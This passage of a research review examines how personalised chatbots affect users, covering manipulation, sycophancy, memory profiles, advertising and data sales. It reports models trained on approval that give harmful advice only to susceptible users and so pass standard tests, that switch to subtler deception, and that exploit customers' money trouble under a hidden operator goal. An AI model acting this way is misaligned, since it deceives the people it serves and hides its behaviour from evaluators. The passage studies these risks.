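People can't always protect themselves by staying alert. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had people choose between two products and estimated that 36% would have switched if the chatbot had promoted the other one. The result was the same among the 61% who noticed the steering. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), 34 people compared manipulative chatbot replies with neutral ones. They readily spotted commercial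 agendas and invasions of privacy, but often missed flattery or took it for ordinary politeness.

To measure how much a user profile adds to manipulation, researchers would need four groups: a helpful and a manipulative chatbot, each with and without information about the user. Suppose the manipulative chatbot's hidden goal raised the rate of harmful choices by 30 percentage points without a profile and by 45 with one. The profile would then account for 15 of the 45 points. The experiment would also show whether a profile makes the helpful chatbot better at steering people away from bad options, which matters just as much to the case for personalisation.

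### Five days of advice

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study of personalised advice published in September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues varied the information a chatbot had about its users. The 992 participants talked to the chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had no information about them. For the second, it received summaries of their earlier conversations. For the third, it received a profile based on a long survey about their personality, life events and habits.

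Repeated use mattered more than personalisation for several outcomes. Over the course of the study, people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Neither kind of personalisation changed these trends or significantly affected how much people regretted sharing information. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

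To test for over-reliance, the study ended with a task in which people listed unusual uses for a household object, with suggestions from the chatbot. Some of the suggestions were impossible, and people thought part of their bonus depended on avoiding those. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, by about half a suggestion on average, but this came from an exploratory analysis that didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

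After the first session, both personalised groups reported less willingness to follow the chatbot's suggestions than the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which seems to know too much too soon may feel intrusive. That can't easily explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But that chatbot already had instructions to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions themselves may have caused the difference. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group.

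Over the week, people in the control and memory groups also became less comfortable seeking advice from friends, acquaintances and experts. In the survey group, comfort with friends and experts remained steady, although only the result for experts clearly differed from the control group's. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend. If they are right, how a system gets its information may matter as much as how much it has.

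### Warmth and memory

A longer trial tested the effects of a chatbot's memory and friendliness separately. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They also randomly varied whether the chatbot could access the person's earlier chats.

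Access to chat history had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. It did move ratings of the chatbot away from tool and towards friend, by 2.98 points on a 100-point scale, and raised ratings of how conscious AI seemed by 4.53 points. People noticed the memory. Those who had it rated how much the chatbot remembered at 83.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.0 for those who didn't.

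Warmth had much larger effects. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones moved people 14.48 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and 11.01 points towards seeing AI as conscious. People were also sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their wellbeing was no better. At first they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session this gap had shrunk to 4 points, while their sadness at parting had grown. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

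An operator could therefore encourage attachment without storing anything about its users. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level of warmth.

### What people tell a chatbot

A model that gets people to reveal more can build a better profile of them. In DeepMind's advice study, the three groups reported revealing similar amounts, but the transcripts suggest a difference. The number of personal disclosures rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. Averaged over the week, the count was 3.04 in the control group and 3.34 in the memory group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

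This evidence is tentative, but people may tell a chatbot more because it remembers them, without feeling that they are being more open. Each disclosure goes into the summary that shapes the next conversation, which could encourage further disclosures. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps building after five days or soon levels off.

A chatbot can also be designed to extract information. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested several strategies for doing so. The two most successful were based on benefits to the user, where 39 of 40 people disclosed personal information, and on social give-and-take, where 40 of 43 did. On an ordinary form, 12 of 50 did. The researchers ran the form as a separate experiment and compared it with their best chatbots, so the comparison probably overstates the chatbots' advantage somewhat. The gap is still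 very large, and it suggests that an operator with no profile of a user could quickly obtain one by asking in the right way.

### Feeling known

People are poor judges of whether a model is using information about them. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed people one reply from each of the four models and asked which they liked best and which felt most personalised. As with their ratings, the version tuned to the individual was the favourite, and the version with a profile in its prompt came last.

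The answers about personalisation came out in the same order. The version that had a written description of the user felt least personalised, and the one tuned to everybody's ratings felt more personalised than the untuned model, although neither of those two had any information about the individual. In 79.4% of cases, people picked the same reply as their favourite and as the most personalised, so they may have taken a good answer as a sign that the model knew them. Similarly, in the four-week trial, among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one did. Users who trust a chatbot because it seems to know them could easily be mistaken about what it knows.

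In PRISM-X, people also said what they would pay for each model. They offered 43 cents a week more for the version tuned to them, and 33 cents more for the version tuned to everyone, than for the untuned model. The bids were hypothetical, but if users would pay only about 10 cents a week more for individual tuning than for general tuning, subscriptions alone give companies little reason to fund it. Companies that sell advertising may have a stronger reason.

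When a model's replies were one point more concrete on a ten-point scale, people rated them 4.9 points higher out of 100, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy. A developer could therefore win a good deal of approval with useful detail, but training on ratings rewards sycophancy too.

People also cared about how a system learns about them. The average acceptability score was 74.2 out of 100 for methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as ratings and stated preferences, and 52.5 for methods that infer things about them. People were least comfortable with systems using physiological responses and psychological traits. Chat history scored in between because people found it useful but felt it gave them less control. ChatGPT's automatic profiles rely on inference, which people found less acceptable.

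### What the designs can't reach

Researchers can't ethically cause the harm they most want to measure. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions and excluded people with physical or mental health conditions. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements in their manipulation study. King (2026) warns in Google DeepMind's summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. King adds that the company is still working out how to test more sensitive subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs, where people may be easier to influence.

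Safeguards in an experiment can also remove the behaviour that might cause harm. In a pilot of the advice study, the chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions to prevent this. They were right to protect their participants, but the main study then couldn't show what an emotionally intense chatbot with a good memory would do. Its results describe a personalised model designed to protect its users, which is the kind that worries critics least.

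The participants were paid volunteers. In the advice study, they earned $20 an hour to discuss topics the researchers had chosen, plus a bonus for finishing all five days. About 90% of those who completed the first session stayed to the end, and drop-out was similar in all three groups. Because participants were paid to return, the study couldn't test whether memory brings unpaid users back, which is the effect that would benefit an operator that depends on engagement. Someone who opens a chatbot at two in the morning because worry is keeping them awake is also in a different state from someone completing a scheduled task.

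The longest trial lasted only four weeks, and its results changed during that time. The appeal of warmth faded while attachment grew, so the first session alone would have been misleading about both. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) followed 120 people for a week after they had read manipulative replies, and report that the effects of false authority faded most slowly. But they measured persistence with their own index, which is hard to relate to actual decisions, and they didn't vary the information available to the model.

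The chatbots in the experiments also had little time to build profiles. By the last day of the advice study, the memory group's chatbot had summaries of four short conversations, whereas the borrower's had a year of chats and her bank records. Researchers couldn't easily build such a profile for an experiment, but companies already hold millions of them. A company could ask for volunteers among its long-standing users, switch memory off for a random half and compare the two groups' decisions, disclosures and wellbeing over the following year. The trial wouldn't expose anyone to new risks, but only the companies could run it.

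## Tests on models with simulated users

Outside researchers can't switch off memory for half of a company's users, but they can test models with simulated users. In the tests below, each user is a script, a stored profile or a second language model, and the researchers study the model that answers.

In the simplest design, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once alone and once preceded by a user profile, and compare the answers. Only the profile changes, so a consistent difference across thousands of pairs must come from it. Such tests can also simulate distressed or indebted users without putting anyone at risk.

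### Agreement that the user hasn't earned

Most of these tests measure sycophancy. Counting every agreement would overstate it, because users are sometimes right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from 953 invented people, and wrote each message to tempt a model into agreeing with that person. A grading model, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, scored the answers.

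Without any personal information, the models agreed inappropriately in roughly 22% of cases. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depends on the profile describing the user.

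The effect weakened when a 32,000-token conversation, about the length of a novella, came between the profile and the message. The total increase was then 2.42 points if the conversation was about mathematics, science and coding, and 3.53 points if it was one of the person's own. Without a profile, personal conversations still raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they were someone else's, so deleting the profile would remove only part of the problem.

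Invented profiles are tidier than the notes a real chatbot keeps. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) based its profiles on real chats. Thirty-eight American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 queries each, and the researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. The profiles raised the share of answers that found no fault with the narrator by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. They made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

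Giving the first three models the full conversations instead had much smaller effects (12, 2 and 4 points). The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profiles. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by rewording a prompt, without removing memory.

The size of the effect also depends heavily on the choice of questions. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models on cases where stored memories could make a model sycophantic. These cases came from an automated search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the 97% shows that such cases exist for nearly every model, not how often assistants with memory flatter their users. The messages in the Meta study were also meant to be tempting, so its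 6.97-point figure isn't an estimate of everyday behaviour.

### Stray details and missing options

A profile can distort an answer without making it more agreeable. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* introduces PRISK, a set of 3,000 test cases for three such risks, and applies it to 13 models. Each model answered with no personal information, with a profile, with memories retrieved from past chats, and with both. The profiles covered ten attributes, including health, economic status and emotional state. These are the average scores out of 100:

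| Risk | What a high score means | No personal information | Profile and memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant personal details | The answer leaves out details that don't bear on the question | 100 | 54 |
| Narrowed options | The answer includes most of the options useful to this user | 81 | 40 |
| Bias toward the user's view | The answer doesn't drift toward what the user prefers | 87 | 25 |

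The first drop is partly due to the test's design, since a model with no profile can't misuse one. The third score compares each answer with a generic one, so it may penalise some harmless adaptation. The researchers note that users of a companion app might welcome behaviour that would be out of place in a factual answer.

The second drop is harder to excuse, because the omitted options would have been useful to that particular user. Which ones the models left out varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. This is a problem for Gârbacea's argument that personalisation is a remedy for narrow answers, since each user saw fewer of the options that suited them. Tailored answers may still differ more from one user to the next, which PRISK doesn't measure.

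The content of the profile clearly drove the bias toward the user's view. When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of answers switched to the opposite side. It is less clear that profiles are worse than memories. A profile alone reduced the first score to 51 on average, while memories alone left it at 95. However, the profile was always present, while the system retrieved memories only when it determined that the question needed them.

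The researchers also had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0, but its score for including useful options rose only from 30.6 to 38.9. Apparently, a user's illness can still determine which options a model offers even after the model stops mentioning it.

### Advisers and debaters

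Personalisation doesn't always make a model more deferential. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), nine models answered questions with and without a persona made of random traits, such as age, education and personality. A judging model then compared the two answers, so a result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

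On 250 requests for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally validating than the generic one 65.8% of the time. It was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 26.8% of the time, so personalisation also made the models more willing to say that the user was asking the wrong question. On 250 stories in which the user was at fault, the personalised answers were again more validating (63.8%), but they assigned the user about as much responsibility as the generic ones.

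The result was the opposite in debates, where the models defended a position on one of 100 topics and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. The personalised reply was more open to the user's view 70.4% of the time. In a check on one model, a description of Washington DC of similar length did not have this effect.

Kelley and Riedl conclude that the effect depends on the model's role. An adviser uses facts about a person to diagnose the problem, while a debating partner uses them to find common ground. This is plausible, but the questions and measures changed along with the role, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role's effect. The judging model also counted words like "might" and "perhaps" as signs of openness, and a debater can hedge without conceding anything.

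A longer test supports that doubt. Over ten rounds of debate, giving Qwen3 235B a persona of its opponent didn't make it abandon its position significantly more often. The rate rose significantly only when the opponent, played by the same model, filled its arguments with personal experience.

### When approval becomes the reward

Developers can also train models on users' reactions, which rewards a model for pleasing the user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a reward model on the "Love" reactions users gave to replies from Meta's chatbot, and using it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

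In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what training on user feedback could do if some users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on approval and disapproval from simulated users in several settings, including conversations about personal problems. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged choices that would hurt them. The two groups had different short background descriptions.

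Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and behaved badly only with them, while everyone else still got appropriate advice. Nobody had told the model to single anyone out. It learned to do so because this earned the most approval, as the other 98% would not have approved of bad advice.

An average score can easily miss a model that mistreats only susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, mistreating all of them would raise the overall failure rate by only two percentage points. Standard tests may miss even that increase, because their questions lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, it scored no differently from the original model.

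Their attempts to fix the problem worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in a booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had gone through and began a subtler deception, talking users out of booking.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports that most wrong answers on four existing memory benchmarks occur because the system failed to retrieve the right memory. Those benchmarks therefore reveal little about whether a model defers too much to the right memory once it has retrieved it.

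In a later study, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a small Qwen model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 posts from the same kind of Reddit forum, half of them by people readers had judged to be at fault.

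The original model sided with 34% of the people at fault. Training without validation-seekers left that figure about the same, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share of the training users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who weren't, but it became more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty hardly helped, since the rate rose by 11 points among people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who didn't ask.

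When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model flattered selectively instead. It sided with at least 96% of the users who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. Among the other users who were at fault, it sided with fewer than the original model did.

This experiment is directly relevant to the dispute between Gârbacea and the critics of personalisation. Trained with the same reward, the model flattered everyone when it lacked information about its users, and mainly flattered the people who wanted it when it had that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues' theory of averaging would predict the first result. Withholding the profile meant somewhat less flattery for people who wanted validation, but more for people who wanted the truth. Neither version is a good adviser, because both were rewarded for approval. However, the result comes from one small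 model in one setting, and real users seldom say that they want validation.

*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that reward models gave identical answers different scores when only the description of the user changed. For anxious users with little confidence, one reward model raised the score the most and another lowered it the most. Training could therefore favour or neglect vulnerable people depending on which reward model a developer chose.

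### A goal the customer can't see

An operator can make a model exploit users without further training by writing a goal into the prompt. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions that money is extremely tight. With no hidden goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When the prompt told it to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

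Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models in 540 everyday situations. They first recorded which option each model preferred, then told it to promote the other one. To see whether the models targeted weakness, they compared the replies to customers who disclosed a difficulty and to otherwise identical customers who said the opposite, for instance that money was not an issue.

Fourteen of the models followed the hidden goal, and 12 of them used the customer's distress or money trouble to support it. Across the nine open models, the goal increased this kind of exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those with plenty. Customers who admitted to knowing little were not exploited more, and the models used that admission slightly less than they used customers' statements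 that they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a capable model does not have to comply.

This resembles the case of the indebted borrower, except that the customers revealed their difficulties in the same message as their question, so a ban on stored profiles wouldn't have protected them.

### Simulated people as listeners

Some researchers also simulate the person's reaction. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, Grisold and Schneider (2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, with three language models playing the participants. Over seven rounds, the participants exchanged views with one another and, in most conditions, with an AI assistant. The researchers then measured how far the final average opinion was from what it would have been without the assistant.

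In mixed groups, an assistant instructed to disagree shifted opinion more when it had a profile of the participant's characteristics, such as religion. It shifted opinion by 0.211 points on a five-point scale with the profile, compared with 0.123 when it knew nothing about the participant and 0.098 when it saw only their latest answer. A profile also increased the influence of an assistant instructed to agree, but made no significant difference to a neutral one.

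A neutral assistant without profiles still had some influence, which was greater in groups of similar people (0.123) than in mixed ones (0.069). Grisold and Schneider think the assistant interrupted the tendency of like-minded people to reinforce one another's views. They acknowledge that their measure captures the size of a shift but not its direction, so these numbers alone aren't enough to establish that opinions became more moderate.

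In the first comparison, the profile added 0.088 points, or about 2.2% of the scale's range. That is roughly five times the 0.43 percentage points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured in real people. The two studies differ in many ways, but there is reason to expect simulations to exaggerate the effect, because a simulated participant is built from a short list of traits and an assistant with the profile writes its argument for those same traits. A real person has a job, a family and a history that the profile leaves out, and may ignore an argument aimed at their religion.

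As PRISM-X showed, simulated users are also least accurate about the differences between individuals, which tailoring depends on. The tests that score only the model's answer avoid this weakness. They show that a profile can make a model flatter, omit options or exploit a difficulty, but only experiments with people can show whether anyone believes the flattery or takes the voucher.

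## Deployed systems: what they know about users and how it has been used

Researchers wrote the profiles for most of those simulated users, whereas deployed chatbots compile profiles from what real people tell them. It is harder to establish whether anyone uses these profiles against the people they describe, because much of the evidence shows only that a system could do so or that somebody would gain from it. There are a few documented attempts, but proving an effect also requires showing that the attempt worked and that the profile helped.

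### What ChatGPT writes down

The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right to study ChatGPT's memory entries, which are short notes it saves for use in later chats. They analysed chat histories donated by 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe, and found 2,050 memory entries in 65 of them.

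Only 84 of the notes (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT wrote the rest unasked. The researchers searched for words like "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some requests, but probably too few to change the result much. OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to save details that might be useful later.

About 28% of the notes contained personal data as EU law defines it, such as a name or facts about someone's finances. Data in categories the law specially protects, such as health and religion, appeared in only 7% of notes, but 54% of participants had at least one such note. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o labelled the notes and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on these categories.

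The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, but they counted any reference to a mental state. Nearly three quarters of these notes recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal. Some were more revealing, such as one that recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. Another, which would be very useful to an operator looking for people to exploit, recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

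Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users said. This figure measures how far the words in a memory overlap with the user's messages and ChatGPT's earlier memories, so one mistaken memory could count as support for the next. The overlap with only the message that prompted the memory was 47%. When GPT-4o judged the meaning instead, it rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved a memory that they liked Nirvana.

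A larger study, Zaman and Hoque's *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), analysed about 179,000 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT made more than 95% of memory updates without a command from the user, almost the same share as in the smaller study, and 21% of the conversations contained personal health information. ChatGPT also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. For example, if someone asked about a few bad nights, their profile might still describe them as an insomniac long after they were sleeping well again.

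Both studies examined notes that ChatGPT saved during a conversation. Since mid-2026, ChatGPT's memory has relied mainly on profiles composed in the background, so it now routinely records information without being asked. Users can tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up. OpenAI also designed the new system to update the profile as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. This makes the profile more helpful, but it would also help an operator who wanted to make an offer when a user was having a bad week.

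These studies establish a capability. They don't test whether ChatGPT used any note against the person it described.

### What ordinary text gives away

Deleting the notes would offer limited protection if a model could reconstruct them from other text. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. People reveal such traits through details they don't think of as personal. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne, where the manoeuvre is a familiar part of the traffic rules.

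Human annotators had worked out the correct answers from the same users' posts, so the 85% covers only traits that a careful reader could find. The main change is the cost, which the researchers put at about a hundredth of that of human readers. Hiring investigators to read a million people's comments would be too expensive, but a model can do it cheaply.

More recent open models can build user profiles similar to ChatGPT's. Dash and colleagues gave examples from five users to models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, then had the models write notes about everyone in the sample. Two of the researchers compared these notes with ChatGPT's and rated 78% to 84% of them as very similar, depending on the method. Applying the models to every message, instead of only those that had prompted ChatGPT to save something, raised the share of notes containing sensitive information from 28% to between 32%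 and 35%.

Anyone who holds an archive of chats can use it to build profiles of the users, even if the chatbot had no memory. What a company promises to do with the chats therefore matters more than what it promises about its "memory" feature.

### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. The adverts appear below answers for users of the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), ChatGPT reaches 1.2 billion people a week, so even a small gain per user would be worth a great deal.

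According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company's system uses the current conversation, the advert's text and the advertiser's targeting choices to select an advert. It then ranks the eligible adverts by relevance and advertisers' bids, among other factors. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of the conversation.

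If personalisation is on, the system can also use the person's past chats, stored memories and reactions to earlier adverts. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) described a narrower system in August that used the current topic but not past chats or memories. OpenAI says the system works this way when a user switches personalisation off. Advertisers can also upload email addresses and phone numbers to filter who sees a campaign, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT Ads rolling out audience lists*.

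OpenAI says that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers never see chats or memories, and that adverts can't appear near sensitive topics, including health and politics. Users can switch off personalisation, or remove adverts by accepting fewer free messages. Personalised adverts weren't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Outsiders can check some of these claims, such as those about settings, but they can't check how the system uses a profile to rank adverts.

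The limits may not cover the borrower with $8,000 of card debt. OpenAI doesn't name debt among its examples of sensitive topics, and financial companies can advertise if they meet its criteria. A lender's advert might therefore appear below ChatGPT's advice about her loan. OpenAI also doesn't explain on the page whether a past chat about a sensitive subject can affect which advert appears in a later chat about an ordinary subject.

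*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) mentions safeguards that help keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable contexts. These safeguards require the system to recognise when someone is vulnerable. A less scrupulous company could use the same detector to find such people, so users' protection depends on the company's policy and on whether anyone can check that it is followed.

The separation between adverts and answers is probably the most important limit. In the e-book experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the chatbot had far more influence when it promoted sponsored books than when it only listed them first. An advert below an honest answer is closer to listing. But OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an advert talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. That is closer to active promotion, except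 that the user knows who is paying, and labels did little to protect people in the experiment. If OpenAI's general rule that advertisers see only the messages users send them directly applies here, a sponsored agent would start with less information about the user than ChatGPT has.

In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025), Meta announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and adverts they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or political views to target adverts. Because an advert may appear in a different app days later, users may find the advert harder to connect to something they told a chatbot.

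Both companies therefore have an incentive to learn what their users might buy, and both have built systems that use this information. But an advert for boots is not exploitation, and neither company's announcements show that it targets people's weaknesses. A measurement firm reported early figures in which WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT adverts than its average for paid search, but this comparison doesn't measure how much past chats contributed.

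### When the company fails

A company's promises about user data may not be kept if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its users' chats. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* notes that people talk to these characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange.

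The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's auction of users' chats. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that they said the company had promised never to sell users' data. The archive included the chats of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder disclosed before the auction was a company set up one day before Character.AI picked it. Bell (2026) reports in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* that officials also said the sale would include explicit conversations with children. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes Maryland's attorney general as saying that children had trusted the chatbots with their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears".

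In early December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. The service would continue and user data would move with it, except for accounts and data belonging to people under 18. This addresses the objection about children, but the buyer would still receive adults' chats.

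The sale shows that an archive of intimate conversations can pass to a new owner whom the users never chose. The price covers the whole platform, so it doesn't show what the chats alone are worth, and there is no public evidence that the buyer intends to exploit anyone. But with models like those Dash and colleagues tested, a buyer could turn such an archive into profiles at little cost.

### Attempts to persuade and deceive

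Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. This is the clearest documented attempt to use profiles on unsuspecting people. The accounts used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, and after an outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

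Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports three versions. In the personalised version, one model read the person's posting history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, and another used these guesses to write a reply. The generic version saw only the post. A third used a model trained on comments that had previously done well on the forum. Users of the forum mark replies that changed their minds, which gives these success rates:

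| Comments | Share that changed the poster's mind |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% |
| AI, generic | 17% |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary human users | 3% |

AI comments were far more persuasive than human ones, though this comparison was not randomised and people chose which posts to answer. The profile added one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance with at most a few hundred comments in each group. So this real attempt at persuasion had a sizeable effect, and the generic version achieved nearly all of it. That agrees with the controlled experiments, although inferred demographic facts are again a thin profile. On Susser and colleagues' account, the deception made all three versions manipulative, because people thought they were hearing from a human with relevant experience.

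In *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (August 2025), Goldstein and Benson of Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the government. According to the documents, GoLaxy had built a system to gather data on individuals, create psychological profiles of them and generate messages to suit them. It had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. The documents also describe work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or carrying out psychological profiling.

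If the documents are accurate, they show an incentive, a capability and at least preparation for an attempt, but not that the messages changed anyone's mind. A company selling influence has reason to exaggerate what its product can do, as Cambridge Analytica did, and a profile of a politician may never have been used.

The effect of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get people to click a link or hand over information, is easier to measure. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent test emails to 101 people. When an AI system collected public information about the recipients and used it to write personalised emails, 54% clicked the link. The rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

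The effect is large enough to be convincing even with about 25 people in each group. But the ordinary emails were also less carefully written, so the 42-point gap combines personalisation with better writing. A fairer comparison would test each personalised email against one the same system had written for somebody else. Personal facts probably matter more in phishing than in political debate, because a phishing email, such as a false invitation, has to look as if it comes from someone who knows the recipient.

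### Conversations that people rate highly

A chatbot can do harm without anyone planning an attack. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could leave users with false beliefs about reality or in which users were handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the model.

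Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Rates were much higher on personal subjects, with a moderate or severe risk of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The model seldom invented falsehoods. More often, it enthusiastically confirmed what users already believed, for instance that their relatives and employers were conspiring against them, and users came back for more confirmation.

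About one conversation in 300 showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, and disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user seemed. This suggests that the people most at risk from a bad answer are also more likely to have conversations that could lead to one. It doesn't mean that Claude singled them out, because vulnerable people may ask riskier questions.

Some transcripts showed that harm had probably occurred. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret taking advice never tell the chatbot.

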